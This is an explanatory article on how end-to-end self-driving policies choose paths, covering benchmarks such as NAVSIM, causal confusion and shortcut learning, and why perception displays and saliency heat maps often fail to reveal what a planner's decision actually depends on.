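# Explaining how self-driving policies choose actions, beyond what they perceive

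## How a self-driving policy gets from sensor data to a chosen path

A self-driving policy is the function that maps what a car senses to what the car does. It takes in camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route instruction such as "left". On some vehicles it also takes in data from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its output is usually a path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller converts into steering, throttle and braking. In current research the policy is nearly always a neural network trained on large amounts of driving.

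Passengers, engineers, and courts assigning blame after a crash all have reason to ask why a self-driving car took a particular path. A list of what the car detected does not explain its choice, because a network can detect a cyclist and still base its path on something else. How well the choice can be explained depends on how the policy works internally and how it learned.

### From a chain of modules to one network

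The first successful self-driving cars ran a chain of separate programs, called a modular pipeline. The survey *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) includes Stanley and Boss among these cars. Stanley completed the 142-mile desert race of the US defence agency DARPA in 2005, and Boss won DARPA's urban race in 2007. In a modular pipeline, a perception module lists the cars, lanes and lights nearby, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go, a planning module picks a path and a control module follows it. Each module passes a readable result to the next, so when the car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can check whether the perception module reported a car that was not there or the planning module reacted badly to a real one. The drawbacks are that people have to choose the intermediate results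 by hand, without proof that these are the right ones for driving, and that an early mistake carries over into the later modules.

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a path or command, with no hand-written planning rules in between. Dean Pomerleau built an early one in 1988, and deep learning later made the approach practical. The term covers a range of designs. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) note that control often stays separate. UniAD, a 2023 research model that many later papers use as a baseline, still has learned components for tracking, mapping and forecasting, but its learned planner uses their internal features. Kuznietsov and colleagues judge end-to-end networks much less interpretable than pipelines, where errors are easier to trace to a source.

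Members of the public can now ride in cars driven by learned policies. Uber (2026) announced on 2 September that riders in London could get supervised autonomous trips in cars running the AI Driver from the British company Wayve. Wayve's announcement, on the site of its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, describes a foundation model trained on data from over 70 countries. Just Auto's *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* repeats the company's statement that the system does not use traditional high-definition maps or hand-coded rules.

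Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder for fast reactions, a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) for scenes that need slower interpretation, and safety checks that run while the car drives. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a decoder after the encoder and the vision-language model, which outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. The encoder gives later stages a list of objects, as an older perception module would, along with "rich embeddings", which are long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning. Tsui also reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds Tesla's description of its system similar to Waymo's vision-language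 approach. Company accounts like these give no more detail than a block diagram, so most experiments on explanation use research models that outsiders can inspect and rerun.

### Where perception stops and the decision starts

Zablocki and colleagues divide a driving system's work into perception, reasoning and decision. Perception covers the objects in the scene, their labels, positions and motion, and the intentions of other road users. Reasoning covers how the system organises what it has perceived, including which objects matter, what a parked van may hide and which learned rule applies. Decision turns this into an output, which may be a goal such as turning right, a trajectory or a raw command. A modular car uses separate software for each. An end-to-end network does all three at once, and it is often unclear which of them an explanation method for such a network explains.

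Some notation makes the difficulty easier to state. Let x be the sensor data and e the ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and recent motion (the route instruction usually travels with it). Then

h = E(x),  o = g(h),  τ = d(h, e).

The encoder E turns the sensor data into h, a set of vectors that represents the scene. The decision function d uses h and e to produce the path τ. The auxiliary head g is an extra branch that turns h into a readable output o, such as boxes around cars or a map of distances. Developers train g along with the rest because training on its errors pushes E to retain useful information about the scene. However, τ need not depend on o, which limits what a display of detected objects reveals about the choice of path. Reasoning has no symbol of its own. Some of it may happen inside E and some inside d, and the wiring diagram does not show how much happens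 in each.

One recent experiment can attribute some crashes to the decision step rather than to perception. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, froze UniAD and replaced only its planner with sixteen hand-written ones, which read UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road masks. In the notation above, the replacements compute a path from g(h) and e, whereas UniAD's own planner works mainly from h. Nine of the sixteen drove better than the learned planner in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the best hand-written planner completed the route using the same frozen perception. The readable outputs held enough information to avoid those 31 crashes, so the decision step was at fault. In another 131 runs both planners hit a car, and Look cannot determine how far perception or planning was to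 blame. The experiment also does not explain why UniAD's planner kept driving towards a car that its own perception had reported.

### One planner, step by step

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a compact planner of the current type to study its internal features. The planner, called the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer, uses a single front camera.

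The image first passes through a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. Gagvani and colleagues leave this pretrained network unchanged and train a small adapter on top of it. The output is a list of image tokens, each a vector of 384 numbers that describes part of the view. During training, an auxiliary head predicts depth from these tokens. These steps correspond to E and g.

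The decision function starts with one more vector, the planning query Q. To get its initial value, the network concatenates the route instruction and the car's past motion and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. Four transformer blocks then update Q, leaving the image tokens unchanged. Each block uses attention, which computes a weight for every image token and mixes the tokens into Q according to those weights. After the last block, Q holds, in 384 numbers, whatever the planner has retained about the route, the car's motion and the scene. Gagvani and colleagues used past motion only in the initial query because earlier work had shown that past motion alone can score well on recorded drives, and they wanted to keep the planner from relying on it instead of the image.

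From the final query Q′ a small network generates a set of trajectory proposals, τ₁ to τₙ. Each is a series of speeds and turning rates, which a simple motion model rolls out into positions on the ground. A scoring network then takes each proposed path together with a copy of Q′ and outputs a single number s, a predicted cost. The planner picks the proposal with the lowest cost:

τ = τₖ, where k = argminᵢ s(τᵢ, Q′).

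On held-out scenes from Waymo's open dataset, the chosen path was on average 1.40 m from the human one, slightly closer than the 1.49 m of DrivoR, a strong planner from January 2026. Gagvani and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the scoring step, which often fails to pick the best candidate path. The scoring step is therefore a natural place to look for explanations, but a single score explains little because it doesn't show why a rejected path scored poorly.

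### What the network learns from

Most driving networks learn by imitation. Developers record human drivers, feed the network the sensor data from each moment, and adjust its parameters until its output resembles what the driver did next. With many proposals per scene there is a choice about which of them to correct. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, the paper that introduced DrivoR, correct only the proposal nearest to the human path τ̂:

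L = minᵢ ‖τᵢ − τ̂‖₁,

where the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between the two paths. The other proposals escape correction and can spread over other manoeuvres, so that waiting behind a parked van and passing it may both be on the list.

A recording of this kind shows what the driver did but not why. Suppose that in the training data a driver's braking follows both the brake lights ahead and the car's own first slight deceleration. L does not favour the brake lights, so the policy can rely on whichever cue better predicts the next few seconds. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the expert's action in the training data without being a reason for it. Zablocki and colleagues list the risk of such spurious correlations among the things that make trained driving networks hard to understand.

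A policy can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out paths and receives a numerical reward. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) presents an end-to-end planner that learned with no human demonstrations. DrivoR learns to propose paths by imitation, but its scoring network learns to reproduce the scores computed by a program that has access to the true positions of the surrounding traffic. That program also computes scores for the NAVSIM benchmark, so the way the benchmark defines its score affects which path the car chooses.

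### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and the NAVSIM score

An open-loop test gives the policy the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and scores its plan against the recording, without carrying the plan out. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives on a road or in a simulator, and each action changes what it senses next, so small errors can build up. Open-loop tests are cheap and use real images. Closed-loop tests are closer to real driving, but they need a road or a simulator, and simulated images differ from real ones.

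The traditional open-loop measure is the distance in metres between the planned path and the human one, and it has worked poorly. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular dataset, are simple straight driving. Look lists an average error on nuScenes of 0.35 m for a network that works from ego status, against about 0.65 m for UniAD with all its cameras, even though a policy that ignores its cameras would be dangerous on a road.

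NAVSIM is a compromise between the two kinds of test. As *NAVSIM* (2024) sets out, the policy receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A program then simulates a car that follows this path, ten steps per second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The designers removed scenes where simply holding speed and heading would do; that strategy scored 79% on the raw data and only 22% after the filtering. The result is the PDM Score, or PDMS:

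PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

If either of the two factors in front is zero, the total is zero. A path that leaves the road gets DAC = 0, so it scores zero however comfortable it was. An extended version, EPDMS, has more factors of this kind and more terms.

| Sub-score | What it checks | Role in PDMS | Role in EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Crashes that are the car's fault | Gate | Gate |
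| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | Staying on the road | Gate | Gate |
| Driving direction compliance (DDC) | Keeping out of oncoming lanes | Weight 0 | Gate |
| Traffic light compliance (TLC) | Obeying the lights | Absent | Gate |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance gained along the route, relative to a rule-based planner | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Safety margin to other vehicles | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
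| Comfort (C) | Limits on acceleration and jerk | Weight 2 | Absent |
| Lane keeping (LK) | Staying in the lane | Absent | Weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC) | Further checks on smoothness | Absent | Weight 2 each |

Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100. They have perfect marks for safety and 87.5 for progress, which gives (5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8. They lose points almost entirely because they make less progress than the rule-based reference planner. A network given only the ego status scores 65.6. TransFuser, an older camera-and-lidar model, scores 84.0, and DrivoR scores between 93.1 and 94.6 depending on its training data. The benchmark's designers also retrained TransFuser without its auxiliary heads. Its score fell to 81.6 without the head that draws a map of the scene and stayed at 84.0 without the one that detects objects, which fits the idea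 that a head is useful because of how it changes E during training.

The extended score comes from a second version of the benchmark, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). It ignores a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, for example by crossing into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. The new version also adds a second stage, in which the policy plans again from positions the car might reach four seconds later. The views from these positions are rendered in advance from a 3D reconstruction of each scene. Views closer to the end of the policy's first plan count for more, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Across 83 planners, the result correlated with closed-loop scores at r = 0.89, against 0.83 for a single stage. That is a good correlation for a test that never carries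 out the policy's plans, but a high score is still only indirect evidence that a policy drives well.

A score's omissions matter more once planners are trained on it. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) constructed 42 pairs of paths that matched in almost everything the PDMS measures, but one path in each pair ran against the direction of traffic for an average of 8.80 m. The mean difference in PDMS was about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the smaller ReCogDrive planner moved from imitation learning to reinforcement learning on the PDMS, its score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so training on the PDMS does not always reduce direction compliance.

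DrivoR uses the same kind of formula to choose a path. It predicts the sub-scores for every proposal, Kirby and colleagues combine them as a product of gates and a weighted average, and the proposal with the highest total is selected. The sub-scores are more informative than a single cost because they can show, for example, that a rejected path had better predicted progress but a worse safety margin. The choice also depends heavily on the weights. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports a closed-loop test in which a version of DrivoR without cameras often chose to stand still and never set off. Changing only the selection rule, with the same 64 proposals, raised its driving score from 0.5 to 11.6. The formula can also produce ties. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, Zhu and colleagues found several proposals from one planner tied for the best PDMS, although some of the paths wobbled more than others.

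### What an explanation has to answer

Zablocki and colleagues take their standard from Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, who in 2017 described an explanation as an account, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of these questions:

1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would a change in some given factor have changed the decision?
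3. Why did two similar cases lead to different decisions, or two different cases to the same one?

Suppose a self-driving car stops before a crossing. A pedestrian is standing on the kerb, the car in front is braking, and the self-driving car has already begun to slow down. Naming the main factors means saying which of these d relied on. It may have relied on the car's own slowing, even though that is not a reason to stop. Answering the second question means comparing d(E(x), e) with d(E(x′), e), where x′ is the same scene without the pedestrian. The third question applies if the car drove straight through the same crossing yesterday with a pedestrian in the same spot. The explanation might be a difference in the image or the ego status, or two proposals with nearly equal scores.

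An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. "The car stopped for the pedestrian" is plausible even if the network was only continuing its own deceleration, while a printout of every parameter and multiplication would be faithful but no use to anyone. Zablocki and colleagues warn that asking people to rate explanations therefore risks rewarding the persuasive ones. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that a decision is justifiable if someone can say why it was good, even without knowing how the system computed it. A high driving score such as PDMS justifies a path in this sense, but it doesn't show what the network relied on.

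Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision in one scene, while a global one describes how the policy behaves in general, for instance that it gives more weight to its own speed than to traffic lights. An accident investigator needs a local explanation first, but someone approving a whole fleet needs a global one, and even many local explanations may not provide that.

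Finally, explanation methods differ in when the explanation is introduced. Post-hoc methods probe a finished policy from outside or inside. They work on any network and don't reduce driving performance, but their output isn't guaranteed to be faithful. Built-in explanations come from policies designed with a decision process that people can read, so the explanation is the computation itself. DrivoR falls between the two because people can inspect the rule that combines its sub-scores, but the networks that predict those sub-scores from the image are as opaque as any other.

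## Why a display of detected objects does not explain the choice

The screen in a self-driving car typically shows boxes around nearby vehicles, the lane lines and the colour of the next traffic light. Engineers see a more detailed version when they replay a drive. If the screen shows a red light and the car stops, the light may be the reason, but the picture would look the same if the policy had stopped for another reason.

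### Information that is present and information that the decision uses

Someone who points at the screen to explain a stop may be making any of three claims about a fact c in the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light. The first is that c is present in the network, meaning that it can be recovered from the representation h. The second is that the decision uses c, meaning that changing only the colour of the light can change the path τ. The third and strongest is that the decision uses c correctly, meaning that the path changes as good driving requires when the light matters and stays the same when it doesn't, for instance when the light faces another lane. The second claim implies the first, because a policy can't use information it doesn't have. But a policy can have c without using it, or use it badly.

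A perception output supports only the claim of presence. In the notation of the previous section, the display is o = g(h) and the path is τ = d(h, e), so both depend on h but neither affects the other. If an engineer edits o by hand to turn the red light on the screen green, h stays the same, and d(h, e) gives the same path. If the real light turns green, the image x changes, and so do h and the display, but the path changes only if d depends on the part of h that carries the colour.

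The display and the path usually agree in ordinary driving because both are computed from the same internal representation, h, even though neither affects the other. Zablocki and colleagues warn that "information contained in the representation is not necessarily used by the driving network". Their example is a head that forecasts where other vehicles will go. Accurate forecasts show that h contains information about that motion, but the planner may have chosen its path without using it.

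### Two policies with the same screen

Suppose two policies, A and B, have the same encoder E and the same auxiliary head g but different decision functions. Policy A brakes if the light is red. Policy B brakes if any car is less than 25 m ahead, regardless of the light. At a junction where the light is red and a car stands 20 m ahead, both screens show a red light and a car at 20 m, and both policies brake. If the car were not there, both screens would show a red light and an empty lane, but policy A would brake and policy B would run the light.

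| Scene | Both screens show | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, car standing 20 m ahead | Red light, car | Brakes | Brakes |
| Red light, empty lane | Red light | Brakes | Runs the light |
| Green light, car standing 20 m ahead | Green light, car | Hits the car | Brakes |
| Green light, empty lane | Green light | Drives on | Drives on |

A perfect perception system would not help anyone tell these policies apart at the original junction. The policies act differently only when the light and the other car call for different actions, and even then their screens remain identical.

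Recorded driving may contain few red lights without a queue. If so, those few are the only red lights at which imitation training would penalise a policy like B. Training would still rule out policy B itself, because it would brake constantly in flowing traffic. A more realistic danger is a policy that brakes whenever the car ahead slows down. It would match human drivers at nearly every busy junction but run a red light on an empty road.

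Policy B also shows that a policy can use a fact in the wrong way. Its decision depends on the distance to the car ahead, and it brakes when that distance falls to 25 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop from 50 km/h, so this threshold is enough in town. From 100 km/h it needs about 64 m, so policy B would hit a stationary car even though its screen had shown the car for some time. An investigator who established that B brakes for cars would know that it uses the detected car in its decision, but not why it crashed.

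### Where the displayed objects enter the computation

Architectures differ in how strictly they separate the display from the path. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) separates them completely. It turns camera images into a bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid of vectors covering the ground around the car, which serves as h. Four heads work from this grid in parallel. One draws the road map, one tracks other road users and forecasts their motion, one predicts which patches of ground will be occupied, and one plans the path. The planning head receives only the grid and information about the car itself, such as its route command.

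Operators can therefore switch off the map, motion and occupancy heads while the car is driving, and turn them on for a safety check or to show the user a picture. With these heads off, the system runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Weng and colleagues say this speed gain comes "without compromising on interpretability", and a person can still look up what the network has detected. But the path is the same whether the display is on or off, so the display can't be a step in choosing it.

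Training with the heads improves the planned paths. When Weng and colleagues trained the system without the occupancy head, the average distance from the human path rose from 0.57 m to 0.82 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64%. Leaving out the map head raised neither number, but it increased the share of planned positions in the wrong lane from 1.20% to 3.03%. A display from a head like this is therefore some evidence about the planner, because a planner that drives worse without map training probably relies on something like a map. But these figures are averages over a whole dataset, so they can't show what mattered at one junction.

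In UniAD the separation is less clean. As Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, UniAD's planner starts from a vector that represents the car itself. Earlier modules have already updated this vector with information about tracked road users and the map. The planner combines it with the route command, attends to the bird's-eye-view grid and outputs a path τ̂. It receives no boxes, although the positions of tracked objects enter the forecasting module before it and can affect the path indirectly. One displayed quantity, the predicted occupancy, has a direct effect. A final step replaces τ̂ with the path τ that minimises

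λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ),

where Ôₜ is the predicted occupancy at time t, D is a penalty for coming close to occupied ground, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. Editing the occupancy map would therefore change the path in some scenes. A direct link of this kind doesn't guarantee better driving. In open-loop tests, Weng and colleagues found that UniAD planned better without the step: its collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.16%. They had seen the step produce zigzag paths near groups of objects.

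In a simulated scenario reported in Look, UniAD detects a stationary car 20 m ahead, but its planner keeps driving and hits the car after four seconds. The best hand-written planner, given the same detections, passes the car on the left. Across the 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the hand-written planner in 13. UniAD's detection boxes come from the network's own features, so in this case the network had information about the car. The passenger's screen would have shown the car until the impact whether the planner ignored that information or used it badly.

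A display can also leave out information that the planner has. In one experiment, Weng and colleagues cut off the planner's access to the bird's-eye-view grid and gave it the motion module's results instead. Supplying those results as the module's internal vectors rather than as boxes reduced the average distance between the planned and human paths from 1.10 m to 0.54 m, and the collision rate from 0.97% to 0.14%. The vectors evidently contain useful information that the boxes omit, which is one reason designers connect planners to features that nobody can read.

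Other planners compute the cost of each candidate path from quantities that people can inspect. In *QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024), part of the cost is the predicted probability that something will occupy the ground along the path, so the occupancy prediction directly affects the choice. Biswas and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems whose planners do not use the auxiliary outputs at driving time, and write that in those systems "the planner's decisions cannot be explained by those auxiliary outputs".

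### Causal confusion

This matters in practice because policies often don't act on the objects a human driver would name. There has been evidence of that for some years.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration, a story about two networks that learn to drive from recordings. Model A is given images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians, but model A doesn't, because it has learned to brake when the light is on and the light doesn't come on until the car brakes. Model A could detect the pedestrian and still not brake. This kind of error, in which a policy treats an effect or by-product of the expert's action as its cause, is called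 causal confusion.

Policies for sequential tasks such as driving are especially prone to relying on incidental cues. What happened a moment ago affects everything the camera records now, both the things a driver responds to and incidental things like the dashboard light. The incidental things therefore correlate with the driver's next action. This correlation also holds in the recordings that developers set aside for testing, so a standard test won't expose the problem. The correlation breaks down once the policy is driving, because the policy's own actions then determine what the camera records.

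De Haan and colleagues also measured the effect described in the dashboard thought experiment. They gave policies for simple control tasks and Atari games the expert's previous action as an extra input. In Pong, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the image. The policy with the number predicted unseen expert moves better than the one without it, but scored worse when it played. For driving, they reproduce earlier results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions did better on held-out recordings than one without them, but had more collisions on the simulated road (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55). Because the spread was wide, the driving result would be weak evidence on its own, but the controlled comparison in Pong points the same way.

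If n factors in the scene might cause the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. de Haan and colleagues randomly masked one network's inputs during training so that it could act on any of these sets. To find the right set, they let the network act and measured its reward, or asked the expert what to do in selected situations. They needed these interventions because recordings alone do not in general settle which correlations are causal. A person who compares the screen with the car's behaviour also has only observations. If the car stopped a hundred times with a red light on the screen, but there was also a queue each time, those stops can't show whether the policy responds to the light or the queue.

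Researchers have not solved the problem since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a standing hazard of imitation learning. In two of its examples that come up in driving, a policy given its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and a policy given its recent history learns to repeat its last action. Asking the expert for new labels as the policy drives is a general remedy, but it is expensive, and otherwise each instance has needed its own fix. The paper also mentions that researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is the right diagnosis, since some blame the shift between the recorded situations and those that a policy's own actions lead to.

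### Planners that follow their own speed

In 2023 a small network called AD-MLP matched the best end-to-end planners on the nuScenes dataset without cameras, using only the car's own state (its "ego status") and past path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They first removed the past path, which might have leaked information about the answer. The resulting network, Ego-MLP, received only speed, acceleration, heading and the route command. They then compared it with two end-to-end planners from 2023, UniAD and VAD, testing one version of each that gave the ego status to its planner and one that had no ego status at all.

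| Planner | Cameras | Ego status in planner | Distance from human path (m) | Collision rate (%) | Paths that cross a kerb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |

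Giving the planners ego status cut their distance from the human path by more than half. Planners with both cameras and ego status got no closer to that path than Ego-MLP, which uses ego status without cameras and had a distance of 0.35 m. Cameras did help the car stay on the road. UniAD's error rate on that measure was about half of Ego-MLP's.

Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs. When they replaced the camera feed with blank images, VAD's perception collapsed, but its planned paths hardly got worse. Changing the speed input had a large effect, and at a false speed of 100 m/s the planner produced absurd paths. With the cameras working, VAD can display cars, lanes and kerbs correctly, but the planner cannot have been relying heavily on that information in most of these scenes, because its plans were nearly as good without it.

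These results depend on the mostly straight driving in nuScenes, which newer benchmarks such as NAVSIM largely filter out, and they don't hold for every planner. Weng and colleagues retested AD-MLP on the 686 nuScenes moments when the route command was anything other than to keep going forward. It collided in 0.94% of cases, against 0.14% for PARA-Drive without ego status and 0.05% with it. On the full dataset, AD-MLP and PARA-Drive without ego status had nearly the same distance from the human path, at 0.56 m. A planner can therefore rely on its cameras during turns even when the average over all scenes doesn't show it.

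Besides ego status, a policy can rely on the target point instead of the scene (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023, cited in *Look*). The target point is a coordinate on the route ahead that some policies receive as their navigation instruction. A policy that depends on it can stay in its lane by steering towards it, without using the lane markings, even if its display draws those markings perfectly. TerraTransfer++ still uses such a goal, the end point of the recorded route, although that alone doesn't show that it relies on a shortcut. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in some frames a road user with no physical bearing on the car's path shifts the plan as much as a real cause does.

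### Correct objects and a wrong rule

Imperfect perception complicates most of these experiments, because a planner may do better by giving little weight to a noisy camera feed. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) avoid this problem in *PlanT 2.0* with a planner of the same name that has no cameras. Its list of objects is correct because it comes directly from the driving simulator, CARLA. The list includes the true position, size, orientation and speed of surrounding vehicles, as well as moving pedestrians, construction cones and signs, stop signs and traffic lights. The planner also receives a simple road map. It was trained to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert driver, on about 500,000 samples. It drives well by the simulator's standards, scoring 92.4 in closed-loop tests on the Bench2Drive benchmark, against 97.0 for the expert and 86.8 for the best camera-based model in the comparison.

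Gerstenecker and colleagues then edited the list and watched the planned path. In one scene, roadworks block the lane, with a warning sign in front and cones behind it, and PlanT 2.0 steers around them. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or beside the road, it swerved as though they were still in its own lane. When they deleted the cones and left the warning sign in the lane, the planned path ran into the sign. The planner had learned to carry out a fixed manoeuvre when cones appear, wherever they stand, and the sign had no effect even though it was in the input. A display would have shown all these objects in the right places without showing how they affected the path.

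Another shortcut uses the car's own orientation. To pass an obstacle on a two-way road, the expert pulls into the oncoming lane only when it is clear, so in the training data a car that has begun to turn always has a clear road ahead. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by hand in four scenes with oncoming traffic. In all four, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was rotated about 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming cars were still there. The explanation "it pulled out because the road was clear" would have been convincing in almost every recorded drive, but wrong about what the policy was using.

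PlanT 2.0 does not take the car's current speed as an input. In early trials, including it led to worse driving, which Gerstenecker and colleagues attributed to causal confusion. Without it, the planner seems to rely on a different shortcut. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian as the researchers raised the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h. They interpret this to mean that the planner treats a high limit as a sign that the car is already going fast and needs a long distance to brake.

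These findings come from one planner and one expert in a simulator with little variety, and some of the failures depend on how CARLA sets up its scenes. The researchers expect similar flaws in camera-based models trained on the same data but haven't tested this. A policy trained on a fleet's recordings from millions of miles of real roadworks would probably not learn to swerve for cones in the opposite lane. It could still learn a wrong rule wherever those recordings lack cases that distinguish it from the right one.

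### When the perception output is all the planner sees

In a strict modular pipeline, the display comes closer to explaining the choice. The planner computes τ = d(o, e), with the perception output o in place of h. All its information about the surroundings comes through o, so the detections on the display do affect the path. If a pedestrian is absent from o, no planner could have braked for that pedestrian, however well designed. Biswas and colleagues point out that such planners cannot respond to any object whose detection score falls below the reporting threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a pedestrian with a score of 0.4 is left out of o. In a crash investigation, that omission would be a large part of the explanation. In an end-to-end model, a pedestrian's absence from the display would be much weaker evidence, since h might still contain traces of the pedestrian that the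 head failed to report.

PlanT 2.0 describes a rural scenario in which oncoming vehicles drift over the centre line and the car has to make room, but a fence runs along the right-hand side of the road. The expert allows for the fence. The PlanT 2.0 model isn't given fences as input, so it repeatedly hits them.

Even here, explaining the crash requires a fact about the decision step. A missed detection caused the crash only if the planner would have avoided the crash given the correct detection, and that depends on d. To settle this for the crashes that Look could not attribute, one would have to rerun both planners on the simulator's true object positions, a test that Look leaves to future work.

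When o contains all the relevant objects, the display again doesn't help in choosing between rival explanations. Policies A and B could both be modular planners that receive only the light, the car ahead and their own speed. Their screens would then show everything they receive about the scene, and B would still run the red light on an empty road. The policies differ in d, the rule that maps the scene to an action. Engineers who wrote d by hand can look up the line that deals with red lights, but a learned d has no such line. Gerstenecker and colleagues discovered the rule about cones only by deleting the cones and running the planner again.

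## Removing parts of the scene to see what the decision depends on

Deleting an object and rerunning the planner, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did with the cones, takes an extra run for every object. Heat maps, an older approach, usually need only a single run of the network. They colour the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most for the output.

### How heat maps work

Many heat maps start from the gradient. Let S(x) be a single number from the policy's output, such as the steering angle. The gradient map

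E(x) = ∂S/∂x

gives, for every pixel, the change in S per small change in that pixel. One weakness is saturation. If a network already responds as strongly as it can to a red light, making the light slightly redder changes nothing, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the light decides the outcome. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, adds up the gradients along a series of images that runs from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the real one:

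E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

Other variants take the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels (Grad-CAM) or drop negative values on the way back through the network (guided backpropagation).

VisualBackProp, the first method of this kind for driving, uses the network's activations instead. It combines activations from the late layers, which carry task-relevant information at a coarse resolution, with those from the early layers, which add finer detail. It is fast enough to run in a moving car. As Zablocki and colleagues recount, Bojarski and colleagues applied it in 2017 to PilotNet, an end-to-end network that steers from camera images. The highlighted pixels lay on lane markings, road edges and other cars.

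Attention maps show weights that the policy itself computes. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built an early example. Their network turns an image of 80 × 160 pixels into a grid of 10 × 20 cells, with 64 numbers per cell. A small learned function f scores each cell from its numbers xᵢ and the network's memory h of earlier frames, and the weight of the cell is

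αᵢ = exp f(xᵢ, h) / Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ, h).

The 200 weights sum to one. The network multiplies each cell by its weight before it computes the steering command, so a cell with a weight near zero can contribute very little. To draw the map, Kim and Canny enlarged the grid eightfold, blurred it and laid it over the image. Such maps are not always readable. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) reports that adding plain attention to a driving network called ChauffeurNet produced "vague and verbose" maps.

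Zablocki and colleagues point out that heat maps show where the important regions of an image are, while people often want to know what would have to be different for the decision to change. A bright patch over a traffic light doesn't show whether the light's colour mattered. Like a display of detected objects, it also doesn't show which rule the policy applied to the light.

### Heat maps that do not depend on the network

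A heat map can look right and have nothing to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. A map that explains the trained network should change completely. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values lost all relation to the original map almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible, so a viewer could easily have missed that the network no longer worked.

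In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks reproduced more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has memorised its answers without learning what a handwritten zero looks like. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the zero as evidence for the network's answer.

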